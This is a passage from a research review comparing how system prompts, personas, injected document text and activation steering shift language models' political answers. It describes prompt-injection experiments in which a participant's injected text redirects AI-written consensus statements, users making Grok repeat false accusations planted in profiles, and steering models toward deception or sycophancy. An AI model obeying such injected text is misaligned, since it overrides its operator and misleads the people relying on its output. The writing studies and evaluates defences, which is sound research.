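Translation also changes models' answers. Gurgurov and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test in 14 languages to seven open models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion weights, Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion, and Aya Expanse with 8 and 32 billion. They used 11 versions of the phrase that introduces each statement, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition". They took the statements from the test's own translations and did not reword them, so this is a milder test of wording than the rewrites by Huang and colleagues.

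Every model gave significantly different results in different languages. For Aya Expanse 32B, 53 of the 91 possible pairs of the 14 languages differed significantly on the social axis and 44 on the economic axis. For Llama 3.1 8B, 19 pairs differed on the social axis and 2 on the economic axis. English answers were among the most left-libertarian, especially in larger models. Aya Expanse 8B's answers in most languages were near the centre or spread around it, but its Turkish answers fell in the authoritarian right quadrant.

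Larger models in all three families scored further towards the libertarian left overall, but this did not always hold in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian. An experimenter therefore can't use an unsteered score in English as the starting point for a test in Turkish. The results don't establish why the languages differ. Possible reasons include the culture reflected in the training text, the translation of the statements and the models' weaker grasp of some languages.

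The rate of usable answers also differed. Llama 3.1 8B almost always complied in English, but its average for unusable responses in Russian was 29.3, which Gurgurov and colleagues label a count in their table and a percentage in their text. A count of 29.3 would be nearly half of the 62 statements.

They then tried to shift the same Llama model with a form of activation steering aimed at attention heads, the parallel attention calculations within each layer. The model has 1,024 heads. For each one, they trained a simple classifier to tell liberal from conservative texts, using 1,280 examples of each, and the best classifier was right 90% of the time. They selected the 256 most accurate heads and added to each one's output

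α × σ × v

Here v is the difference between the head's average output on the two kinds of text, scaled to length one. The factor σ is the standard deviation of the head's usual output along that direction, so the push is proportionate to each head's outputs. With α set to 25, the average position on the compass moved the intended way for all 11 introductory phrases in English. Vectors made from English texts also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

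Steering also made more answers unusable in some languages. In English, unusable answers stayed below 2 on average. In Turkish they rose from 0.6 to 32.8 with steering in one of the two directions, which would be more than half of the test, and in Romanian from 2.9 to 25.6. The compass position then depends on the statements the model still answered, which may not be a fair sample. Gurgurov and colleagues compared the steered model with the unsteered one but not with a system prompt, so their results show that steering can move the model's views, but not that it works better than a system prompt.

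### How far system prompts and personas shift answers

Early evidence that prompts can shift a model's stated views was mixed. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues tested models on 1,498 questions from American opinion surveys. They also tried prompting the models to express particular viewpoints, which Gurgurov and colleagues describe as ineffective. Later work with newer models and more detailed personas found clear shifts.

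*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) gave open models synthetic personas (invented descriptions of people) and had them take the Political Compass Test. The personas changed the political position of every model tested. Larger models covered a wider range of positions, although the paper's checks with other prompt wordings qualify this finding. The shifts were related to the occupations, interests and cultural signals in the descriptions as well as to explicit political labels, so a persona that an operator adds only for style may have political effects.

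It is hard to tell which part of a persona changes a model's answers. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), which studies moral decisions, criticises earlier experiments for changing one trait without controlling the others. A model told that it is a farmer may also answer as if it were older, rural and male. The paper therefore assigns six dimensions of a persona systematically and examines how combinations of them affect moral judgements. Similarly, if a system prompt combines a role, a tone and a political position, the experimenter needs to compare it with a version that omits only the position to measure the position's effect.

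Neumann and colleagues compared the effect of putting the same information in the system prompt and in the user's message. They tested six commercial models from 2024, one larger and one smaller from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In one condition, the system prompt identified the user as a member of a group, such as socialists or Christians. In another, the user's message gave the same identity after the words "I am". Each model then described each of 50 groups to each of 50 audiences, for a total of 2,500 descriptions per model in each condition.

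A classifier scored how negative each description was. For each described group, Neumann and colleagues subtracted the least negative score across the audiences from the most negative, then averaged these ranges over the groups. The table gives the average range when the identity was in the system slot minus the average range when it was in the user slot.

| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
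|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini: −0.003 | GPT-4o: 0.127 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.335 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B: 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 0.197 |

Such classifiers normally report a probability between 0 and 1, so a difference of 0.335 is large. But the range depends on the two most extreme of 50 audiences, and a typical description may have changed far less. For example, when the system prompt specified a socialist audience, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who serve to preserve inequality and the exploitation of workers, but when the user claimed to be a socialist, it described them as people who draw on ideas from both left and right.

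Neumann and colleagues attribute the gap to position, but the wording also differed between the two slots. Only the system prompt instructed the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". The larger shift in the system slot could come from the position, the extra instruction or both. Separating them would take two more conditions, one with the full instruction in the user's message and one with only the identity in the system prompt. The experiment is good evidence that a short system prompt can make a model's descriptions of political groups much more partisan, but weaker evidence about the effect of position.

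A second experiment used decisions instead of descriptions. The models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, including organ transplants and disaster relief, and Neumann and colleagues compared each ranking with the one the model gave when it knew nothing about the user. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

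With four cases and no ties, there are six pairs, so swapping two neighbours gives a Kendall's tau of (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. In five of the six models, rankings differed more from the control when the identity was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, although Neumann and colleagues also describe the two sets of deviations as similar in size. In one transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro reversed the order of the second and third patients depending on whether the user was identified as Black in the system prompt or in the user's message. With the system prompt, it also began imitating Black American speech, which nobody had explicitly requested.

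### The same model in an app and through an API

In October 2026, news outlets reported that chatbots which declined to give voting advice in their apps gave it freely when researchers used an API, which lets developers build a model into their own software. The primary study is by Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. It covered nearly 500 races for the US Congress and state governorships. The researchers asked each model whom to vote for and told it to name one candidate without hedging.

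IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97%. The two models picked the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races. *Grok за республиканцев, GPT за демократов* (Antipov, 2026) adds that the percentages cover only answers that named a Republican or a Democrat, so they resemble forced-choice scores that exclude refusals.

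The consumer apps declined to recommend anyone when asked the same question. OpenAI objected that the API test does not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. That is a fair point about what users see, but the refusals do not show that the apps' models have weaker leanings. Parikh said that simple prompts got recommendations from the apps too, and that these largely matched the API results.

An app can differ from the API in its model version, search tools, filters and memory of the user, as well as its system prompt, so the gap between their results doesn't isolate the prompt's effect. The API may not be a baseline free of system prompts either. Antipov reports that Convovo counted about 1,240 extra tokens in every request to Grok, which the team could neither see nor change. Parikh suspects they are hidden instructions, though nobody outside xAI knows what the tokens contain or whether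 they affect the answers. Grok's measured score may therefore already include the effect of a hidden system prompt.

Web search had a large effect. In a later test on 30 races, the researchers turned search off and supplied the candidates' names. GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 24 races and a Republican in one, and declined in five. Grok declined in 27 and chose Democrats in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in its weights, while Grok's depends on the search terms and sources. The sample is small and the researchers changed two things at once, but Grok clearly no longer favoured Republicans.

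The result also shows how a forced-choice score can mislead. Counting only the races where a model chose, GPT picked the Democrats in 24 out of 25, a score of 96, and Grok picked them in 3 out of 3, a score of 100. Grok therefore appears more partisan than GPT, although it refused to choose nine times out of ten.

To isolate the effect of a system prompt, an experimenter has to add the prompt while keeping the model version, search setting and route of access fixed. An auditor who suspects a covert slant in a finished product usually can't do this, so it is easier for them to measure any slant than to find its cause.

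### Role-play, compliance or a changed disposition

Even a reliable shift in a model's stated views could have three explanations. The model may be answering as a character it is playing. It may be following an instruction about one subject, as a lawyer argues a client's case. Or the prompt may have changed the model's disposition, its general tendency to favour certain views, for as long as the prompt remains in the conversation.

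The main test is whether the shift extends to questions outside the prompt's subject. Suppose the system prompt asks for arguments in favour of a land value tax and the user asks about rent control. A model that is only following the instruction should give the same answer on rent control as it would without the prompt, so a different answer means the prompt's effect goes beyond what the operator asked for.

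Even when a model's stated views also shift on topics the system prompt doesn't mention, the model may still be role-playing, because a character has opinions about many things. A model playing a socialist campaigner will probably favour rent control without being told to. Asking the model to set aside any role and give its own assessment can help test for this.

| Question to the model | Compliance | Role-play | Changed disposition |
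|---|---|---|---|
| Should the country adopt a land value tax? | Shift | Shift | Shift |
| Should cities limit rents? | No shift | Shift, if the character would have a view | Shift |
| The rent question, with a request to leave any role aside | No shift | Little or no shift | Shift |

The predictions in the table are rough because a model may stay in character despite the request, or it may treat the request as an instruction to sound neutral, which would hide a changed disposition. The test therefore also includes the unsteered model's answers to the same request.

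The ranking experiment by Neumann and colleagues comes closest to this test. Its system prompts stated the user's identity, and the models changed how they prioritised patients and disaster victims, a topic the prompts did not mention. But the instruction to stay true to the identity applied to every question, so a changed answer to an unrelated question could still be compliance. Some answers looked more like accidental role-play. The models, especially the smaller ones, sometimes wrote as though they had the user's chronic illness themselves. One instruction can thus produce more than one of these effects, and an average over all the answers would mix them.

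*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* linked political shifts to certain occupations and hobbies. This also fits role-play, since people in different jobs tend to vote differently. *Navigating the digital spectrum* proposes a more demanding check of whether a political persona changes how a model classifies sensitive texts when the model isn't asked for an opinion.

There is stronger evidence that the effects of fine-tuning spread to other topics. Graham and colleagues trained models on economic answers and found that the shift spread to criminal justice and cultural taste. Experiments that compare a system prompt with fine-tuning or a steering vector should therefore ask every version of the model the same questions about topics that the prompt or training didn't mention. A vector made from left-wing and right-wing texts on many subjects may well change answers about immigration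 as well as the tax. This would be a problem for an operator who wants the model to argue for one policy, but useful for one who wants it to have a consistent political character.

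## Testing the same instruction as injected text

An instruction that works in a system prompt may fail when the same text appears on a web page, because developers train models to give less weight to instructions in fetched documents.

Injected text is therefore a separate baseline, and the appropriate one for any method that outsiders can use. Someone who can supply a picture can use the optimised images that Phute and Balakrishnan computed, but usually can't write the system prompt, so the images have to outperform a plain sentence that arrives with the user's material. A steering vector has to outperform the system prompt, because anyone with enough control to add a vector to a running model can also write its system prompt.

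### The instruction hierarchy

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits OpenAI with the first attempt to solve prompt injection by training. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) argued that models of the time often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the operator's. It compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposed that system messages take priority over user messages, and user messages over third-party content such as search results.

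The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. For example, if the operator sets up a car sales assistant and the user asks it to speak Spanish, it should do so. If a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with the operator's purpose or is unrelated to it, the model should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it can't otherwise continue.

Wallace and colleagues generated training examples with compatible and incompatible instructions. For the compatible ones, they split up a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish", placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to give the answer the whole request would have produced. For the incompatible ones, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. For web browsing, they treated every instruction on a page as incompatible, even a harmless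 one. Under that rule, an instruction on a page to give arguments for a land value tax should have no effect, even if the operator has said nothing about taxes.

OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a similar model that had not seen them. Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data. The trained model also rejected more harmless requests on two test sets designed to provoke that mistake. These are OpenAI's own figures for a model that is now long out of date. They mostly cover hijacked tasks, leaked secrets and unsafe answers, so they can't be used to estimate how far an injected sentence would move a current model's political views.

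Wallace and colleagues also included a prompt baseline, a system message that explained the order of priority. Training the model to follow that order worked far better, although adding the message to the trained model sometimes improved results a little further. Prompting may have done badly because a model without this training has no strong tendency to follow the written rules over injected text that contradicts them.

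Developers have since divided the roles more finely, as in OpenAI's gpt-oss format, and *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies* describes five levels based on systems in production. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that ordinary training data reinforces the ranking, because it consists largely of conversations in which the model obeys the higher roles. A model may therefore be less likely to follow instructions in a page it fetches, which arrives as tool output, than in an article that a user pastes into their message.

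### A two-by-two test

To measure how much an instruction's placement matters, an experimenter can put the same plain sentence in either the system prompt or a document, and run each version with and without a conflicting system prompt. For example, "Argue in favour of a land value tax" could be paired with "Give both sides of tax questions equal space".

| | No conflicting system prompt | System prompt also asks for balance |
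|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the system prompt | How far the operator can move the stated view | How the model handles two contradictory instructions from the operator |
| Sentence in a document | Whether the model follows instructions in documents when nothing opposes them | Whether an outsider can override the operator |

Each cell needs its own unsteered score as a control. An article about land taxes may change the model's answer through its arguments, so the control for the bottom row is the same article without the added sentence. Controls in the right-hand column include the request for balance. The order of the two instructions in the top right cell may matter, so the experimenter should test both orders.

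Suppose the sentence produces these shifts in points:

| | No conflict | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 22 | 12 |
| Document | 18 | 1 |

Moving the sentence from the system prompt to the document reduces its effect by 4 points when nothing opposes it and by 11 when the operator has asked for balance. The 7-point difference suggests that the model uses rank mainly to settle conflicts, as Wallace and colleagues wanted it to do with user messages. A model that followed their stricter rule for browsing would show almost no shift in either bottom cell. An experimenter who tested only the bottom right cell couldn't tell these two models apart.

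The instruction's wording must stay the same in every condition, unlike in the experiment by Neumann and colleagues. Position is harder to hold constant, because the system prompt comes before the question and a document usually comes after it. An experimenter can change the role by putting the document's text in a user message at about the same point in the sequence. But the user has some authority to instruct the model, so this version isn't a prompt injection.

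Graders also have to distinguish between following an instruction and reporting it. A model that summarises the page may mention the page's instruction to argue for the tax. That mention is accurate, but it isn't evidence that the model now favours the tax. A better test is to ask the model a separate question about the tax while the page is still in the conversation.

### Injected opinions in consensus statements

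The doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested whether one participant can take control of a statement that a model writes for a group. It used data from a 2023 British experiment in which groups of about five people wrote their opinions on public policy and a language model drafted statements meant to express their common ground.

Gudiño-Rosero had seven models write new statements from the original opinions on 62 yes-or-no questions. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Apertus 8B, Qwen 3.5, Ministral 3 8B, a small Gemma model, GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-4.1 Nano. Gudiño-Rosero then replaced one participant's opinion with an injected text and had the models write the statements again. The 80 versions of the injected text differed in format, rhetoric and whether they supported or criticised the policy.

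A classifier labelled each statement as agreeing with the policy, disagreeing with it or ambiguous. The analysis included only cases where the original statement matched the majority view in the group, which left 35,521 pairs of statements. The main measure was the share of pairs in which the label changed.

| Injected text | Original statement | New statement | Share of original statements |
|---|---|---|---|
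| Supports the policy | Ambiguous | Agrees | 79.2% |
| Supports the policy | Disagrees | Agrees | 58% |
| Criticises the policy | Ambiguous | Disagrees | 49.2% |
| Criticises the policy | Agrees | Disagrees | 35.3% |

In all seven models, ambiguous statements changed more often than the others. This is worrying for anyone who wants to use such systems on contested questions, where groups are most likely to be evenly split.

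Direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible changed the most statements, while emotional appeals, false authority and misleading statistics changed fewer. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that the models' main weakness is failing to separate participants' text from the operator's instructions, and that persuasion plays a smaller part. The comparison supports this, since each kind of rhetoric replaced one opinion in the same way.

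In nearly all the models, injected texts had more effect when they favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties than when they favoured those of left-wing parties that support independence. Gudiño-Rosero worked out these positions from the parties' 2024 manifestos. The parties take different sides on different questions, so part of the gap may come from the questions and the opinions in each group. The gap doesn't show that the models lean right.

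The raw rates probably overstate the effect of the injected words. Suppose a group is split three to two and the injected text replaces an opinion from the larger side. The remaining opinions are tied, so a model could ignore the injected text and still write a different statement. The analysis also selected cases where a model had judged the majority correctly the first time, and the model would get some of them wrong on a second attempt even without an injection.

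Gudiño-Rosero's test of defences on Llama 3.1 8B suggests how large this problem is. Without any defence, the rate of changed statements was 57.9%. When a detector replaced 99.3% of the injected texts with a note that an opinion had been deleted, the rate fell only to 47.7%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Gudiño-Rosero recalculated the majority without the deleted opinion. Still, nearly half the statements missed the expected stance after almost all the injected text was removed, so much of the original 57.9% probably had causes other than the injection.

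The direction of the injected text still mattered. Supporting text turned 79.2% of ambiguous statements into agreement, so it turned at most 20.8% into disagreement, while critical text turned 49.2% into disagreement. A general tendency to make mistakes wouldn't explain this difference of at least 28 percentage points. A sincere opinion on the same side, put in the same place, would be a useful control. Comparing its effect with that of the injected text would show how much the injection adds to the effect of stating an opinion.

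This experiment is closest to the bottom right cell of the two-by-two test, because the operator wants a fair summary and the injected text contains a request for something else. But the example prompt in the thesis combines the task and the opinions in one text. If the models received everything in a single message, no role marker showed which words came from the operator. To avoid this, Wallace and colleagues advise developers to put the task in the system message and the outside text in the user's message. The same models might do better with that arrangement.

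### Grok and the user profiles

In August 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted false accusations against Musk and violent statements about him on X. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* reports that users had written these statements in their own profiles and then asked Grok to repeat them word for word. X removed the posts and banned some of the accounts. Grok attributed the incident to a "prompt-injection glitch", but a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. xAI had made no formal statement when the article was published.

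The incident shows that text from a profile could pass through Grok into a public post without a filter stopping it. It doesn't show that the text changed Grok's views, because the users had asked Grok to quote it. The incident may not even have been a prompt injection in the sense used here, since the profile only needed to contain the claims, and the instruction to repeat them came from the user in the conversation. In July 2025, by contrast, xAI traced a series of offensive posts to lines in Grok's own instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

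To test whether injected text changes Grok's view, an experimenter would put a political claim in a profile, make sure Grok reads it, and then ask about the subject without asking for a quotation. The control would be the same question with a neutral profile.

### Defences and failed injections

The same slanted instruction can have a large effect or almost none, depending on what else the model has been told. In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026) had five open models summarise transcripts of 100 videos from the floor of the US Congress. Some prompts were neutral, and others used liberal or conservative language to slant the summary. A larger model rated each summary's political neutrality from 1 to 5.

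With neutral prompts, the five models averaged 4.24 for neutrality. With slanted prompts, the scores in the paper's table average 1.72, although the paper's text gives 2.14. Panchagnula and colleagues then added instructions to identify the arguments on both sides and disregard the requested slant, which brought the average back to 4.16. Using a larger model did not prevent slanted prompts from lowering neutrality. Llama 3.1 70B scored 4.40 with a neutral prompt, but 1.30 with a liberal slant and 2.00 with a conservative one.

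The slant in this experiment was in the user's prompt, not in a document. A user who asks for a partisan summary is arguably entitled to one unless the operator has forbidden it. The low scores therefore show that the models complied, but not necessarily that they failed to rank instructions correctly.

Defences can also change answers when there is no attack. Gudiño-Rosero's full defence combined the detector with a step that reduced each opinion to a stance and a short list of reasons, and with training that taught the model to count the stances before writing. It lowered the rate for Llama from 57.9% to 20.2%, but it also changed the stance of about 15% of statements that contained no injected text. An experimenter who tests a model behind such a defence should therefore measure the unsteered scores again with the defence on.

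Recording the exact text that reaches the model also helps. If a filter deletes the sentence about the land value tax before the model reads it, a shift of zero is due to the filter. The same model could give a different result in a product without that filter.

A failed injection doesn't show that the model would resist the same instruction from its operator. Training on the instruction hierarchy is meant to make a model ignore a sentence on a web page but follow the same sentence in the system prompt. Such a model could shift by 0 points in the document test and 22 in the system prompt test. A stranger couldn't make the debating site's model favour the tax by injecting text, but the operator could do it with one line in the system prompt. An outside auditor can usually give a finished product a document but can't edit its system prompt, so the auditor can run only the document test, which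 doesn't measure the operator's influence.

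## Comparing prompts with activation steering for strength

Published comparisons of prompts and steering vectors disagree. In some, a sentence in the prompt is several times as strong as a vector, and in others the vector is slightly stronger. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up their tests, so the scores are hard to interpret without a standard for a fair test.

### A fair protocol

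A fair test uses a prompt that a competent operator might write. The experimenter should write several, or have a language model write them, and pick the one that performs best on a set of tuning questions.

The steering strength α also needs tuning, using questions that don't appear in the test. Suppose an experimenter tries 14 strengths on the same five questions and reports the highest score. With so few questions, some strengths will score well by luck, and picking the highest score favours them. Scoring the chosen strength on fresh questions removes that bias.

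For a fair comparison, it probably matters most that the prompted and steered answers are equally coherent. A larger α usually brings out more of the trait but makes the answers less coherent, so a vector's measured strength depends on how much coherence the experimenter is willing to lose. The experimenter can measure the coherence of the prompted answers, find the α at which the steered answers are equally coherent, and compare the trait scores at that α. Suppose the prompted answers have a coherence of 90 out of 100. At α = 1.2 the steered answers have a coherence of 92 and a trait score of 60, and at α = 1.4 they have a coherence of 86 and a trait score of 72. A coherence of 90 is a third of the way from 92 to 86, so the vector's trait score at equal coherence is about 64.

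Heyman and Vandeputte used this method to test personality traits. On Qwen 2.5 7B, prompts achieved an average trait score of 71.6. An ordinary mean-difference vector scored 74.8 when they let coherence fall to 80, but only 34.8 at the same level of coherence as the prompts.

The answers also have to be long enough to reveal problems that a single "yes" or "no" would hide. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, point out that researchers had mostly studied steering vectors on multiple-choice questions and toy tasks. When they steered models that were writing summaries, strong steering made the models invent facts, and even stronger steering made them repeat the same few words.

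### AxBench

Wu and colleagues designed AxBench to compare many methods on the same targets. It has one steering task for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, and each task has 500 concepts. The concepts come from published descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, so a target might be the Golden Gate Bridge or syntax errors in code.

For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 answers that contain the concept, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary answers. The steering vectors come from these examples. The prompt baseline uses the concept's description instead. A language model turns the description into an instruction, which goes before the user's request.

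The test then takes ten general requests per concept, such as a request for advice or an explanation. The steered model answers each one at 14 strengths, in up to 128 tokens. Five of the requests serve to choose the best strength for that concept, and the score comes from the other five. A language model judges every answer on three questions, giving 0, 1 or 2 for each: does the answer contain the concept (c), is it relevant to the request (r), and is it fluent (f)? The overall score is the harmonic mean:

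score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so it is 0 if any of them is 0. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1), or 1.5. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33. This stops a method from earning most of the marks with a fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the concept, or with text about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the request.

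These are the average scores at layer 20:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1, a steering vector found by training | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

Prompting scored more than three times as high as the mean-difference vector on both models. An answer that avoids a zero on all three questions scores at least 1, so the vector's average of 0.178 on the smaller model means that fewer than 18% of the answers it steered avoided a zero on all three. By the same reasoning, more than a quarter of the prompted answers on that model scored zero.

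The protocol favours steering because it uses the best of 14 strengths for each vector but allows only one attempt at the prompt. It also slightly disadvantages steering, because five requests are too few to find the best strength reliably, but a longer search could hardly close a gap this large. Wu and colleagues found that raising the strength always lowered relevance. At the earlier layers, raising it beyond a certain point also lowered the concept score, so more strength doesn't make up for a weak vector.

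AxBench is good evidence about how well each method gets a requested idea into a relevant answer, but this is narrower than changing a model's stated views. A model can satisfy the judge by working the Golden Gate Bridge into an answer about cooking, but mentioning a land value tax in every answer isn't the same as taking a position on it. Tests on traits and attitudes are needed to find out whether the same ranking applies to opinions.

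### The case for sparse autoencoders

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that inaccurate feature descriptions may partly explain why sparse autoencoders performed poorly. AxBench relied on descriptions that a language model had written, and when a description is wrong, the feature pushes the answers towards something other than the requested concept.

*Steering LLMs?* labels the features differently, using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, it looks for a feature that is active in most posts with that tag and in few other posts. It discards rare tags and features that seem to have little influence on the model's output, then keeps the 50 best matches. It then holds each feature at a fixed value while Gemma 2 9B answers 20 requests of the kind AxBench uses. It tries 20 values, picks the best using some of the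 requests, and scores that value on the rest.

The chosen features scored well above AxBench's sparse autoencoder results. For several forums, they roughly matched AxBench's LoRA score on the 9B model, about 0.6, which is higher than the 0.322 for mean-difference vectors. Prompting still did better. The paper's title says that sparse autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines", and the simple baseline they appear to beat is the mean-difference vector.

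Even this result should be read with care, because the targets were different. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts, which are often more awkward than a tag such as "baseball". Prompting also scored higher on the new labels than on AxBench's, which suggests that the new task was easier. In the paper's own check, steering with 100 randomly chosen features and their old descriptions gave scores close to those in AxBench, so the improvement doesn't come from a general difference in set-up.

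Tuning probably doesn't explain the improvement either. *Steering LLMs?* tuned the strength separately for each feature and describes AxBench as using one value for all, but Wu and colleagues write that AxBench also used the best strength for each concept. The remaining likely causes are better labels and the selection of good features, which are hard to separate with the available evidence. AxBench tested steering on 500 sampled concepts, whatever the quality of their features, while *Steering LLMs?* tested the features that best matched a tag. Someone who wants a model to argue for a land value tax needs a feature for that position, which may not exist.

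*Steering LLMs?* also raises the objection that comparing other methods with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train models to follow instructions. The objection makes sense if the aim is to find out whether a feature represents a concept, since the prompt's score is irrelevant to that question. It matters little to an operator choosing a method, because the available model has already had this training. The paper takes a similar view, describing feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and as more useful in research than in a product.

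AxBench's judge may also be somewhat harsh. *Steering LLMs?* found several answers that discussed the requested topic, or one close to it, but still got 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers more generously than the judge did, but the judge showed no clear sign of favouring one method over another. A harsh judge lowers every method's score but does not necessarily change the methods' ranking.

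### Token-specific steering

Heyman and Vandeputte's token-specific replacement is the strongest challenge to prompting on AxBench. In May 2026 they reported that it scored 0.871 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.120 on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting.

They also tested simpler versions, which show where the improvement comes from. All the vectors in this table learned to reproduce the activations of a prompted model:

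| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Same strength for every token, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Token-specific strength, one layer | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Same strength for every token, all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Token-specific strength, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

Steering every layer made the biggest difference, particularly on the smaller model. Adjusting the strength for each token added a further 0.088 and 0.067. Even with a constant vector, steering every layer beat the prompt on the 2B model and nearly matched it on the 9B model. Older tests that used one mean-difference vector at one layer therefore compared prompting with a weak form of steering, and other tests compared steering with weak prompts.

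On the larger model, the steering method leads prompting by 0.045 on a scale of 0 to 2. Each average covers about 2,500 answers for 500 concepts, so chance could account for a difference of a few hundredths. The lead is clearer on the smaller model, but it came from getting the concept into more answers, while relevance fell noticeably. Unlike prompting, the steering method also learned from AxBench answers written by a larger model, which were better than the 2B model would usually write.

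The personality tests are more relevant to stated views. Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models towards evil, sycophancy and hallucination (confidently making things up), and compared steering with prompting at the level of coherence the prompts produced. On Llama 3.2 3B, token-specific steering at every layer scored 92.5 and prompts scored 91.5. The scores were 96.4 and 95.7 on Llama 3.1 8B, and 83.9 and 71.6 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Single-layer mean-difference vectors scored between 28.9 and 34.8 across the models.

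On the two Llama models, the best steering method and the prompt worked about equally well. Steering did better on Qwen, where prompts worked least well. The steering method learned only from successful prompted answers, so it had more room to improve on the prompt where the prompt failed more often. An operator might get some of the same benefit by rewriting the prompt until it fails less often, but the test didn't include this.

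### Precise instructions and combined methods

Steering was less successful on IFEval, the benchmark of format and language requirements. The table gives the percentage of answers that met the format requirements, averaged across instruction types. The steering column shows results for token-specific steering at every layer, using the version trained to make the prompted answers more probable. The last column shows results for the written instruction combined with token-specific steering at a single layer.

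| Model | No instruction | Prompt | Steering | Prompt and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 72.5 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6 | 66.8 | 68.7 | 83.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8 | 61.8 | 61.1 | 85.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4 | 85.7 | 71.9 | 93.1 |

Steering was nearly as effective as the prompt on three models, but on Gemma 2 9B it fell almost 14 points short and coherence dropped from 94.8 to 82.3. Constant steering at one layer barely worked, raising the share of successful answers on Gemma 2 2B from 10.6% to 10.7%.

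Part of the gap between prompting and steering comes from five types of instruction that include a detail that changes between requests, such as the number of sections in the answer. A written instruction can state that number, but a vector that stands for "use sections" can't. When Heyman and Vandeputte left out those five types, the every-layer method beat prompting on three of the four models.

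Combining the prompt with steering beat the prompt alone on every model, by between 7 and 24 percentage points. Coherence fell by 0.2 points on Gemma 2 9B and by 6 on Mistral 7B. The benefit is clearest on Mistral, where neither method alone got more than about 62% of the answers right and together they got 85.5%. The two methods must fail on partly different answers, or each must have a partial effect that isn't enough without the other.

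It is unclear how much of this gain a better prompt could provide, because the combined method had training examples and a second way to influence the model, while the prompt alone was a single instruction. A prompt that repeated the instruction at the end of the message, or included a worked example, would be a harder baseline to beat.

### Traits, facts and identities

Whether prompting or steering is stronger can depend on the target behaviour. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, including neuroticism, sycophancy, talking like a pirate, writing in capital letters and impersonating Marie Curie. They made a mean-difference vector for each behaviour and added it at layer 15. Each prompt consisted of "You are" followed by a description. GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

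Steering scored slightly higher than prompting on personality traits (90.8 to 87.9) and on misaligned behaviours such as deception (71.3 to 69.4). But prompting scored much higher on stock characters such as pirates and vegans (88.7 to 67.1) and on public figures (89.1 to 51.4).

Bas and Novak explain the pattern by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. A vector can make the model sound more anxious or more flattering because those qualities affect how it says almost anything. Impersonating Marie Curie requires facts about her life and work, which they argue a vector doesn't supply. This is plausible because, when the prompt contains her name, attention lets every later token draw on the activations at that name, which the model has learned to associate with radium and Paris. A vector adds the same numbers everywhere, so later tokens have no name to draw on.

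Steering's narrow wins are less certain than its heavy losses because the two methods weren't compared at equal coherence. Averaged over all trials, steered answers scored 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, while prompted answers scored about 88 for coherence. If the steered personality answers were close to the steering average, the 2.9-point lead wouldn't hold at equal coherence. Steering lost on public figures even though the comparison allowed its text to be much worse.

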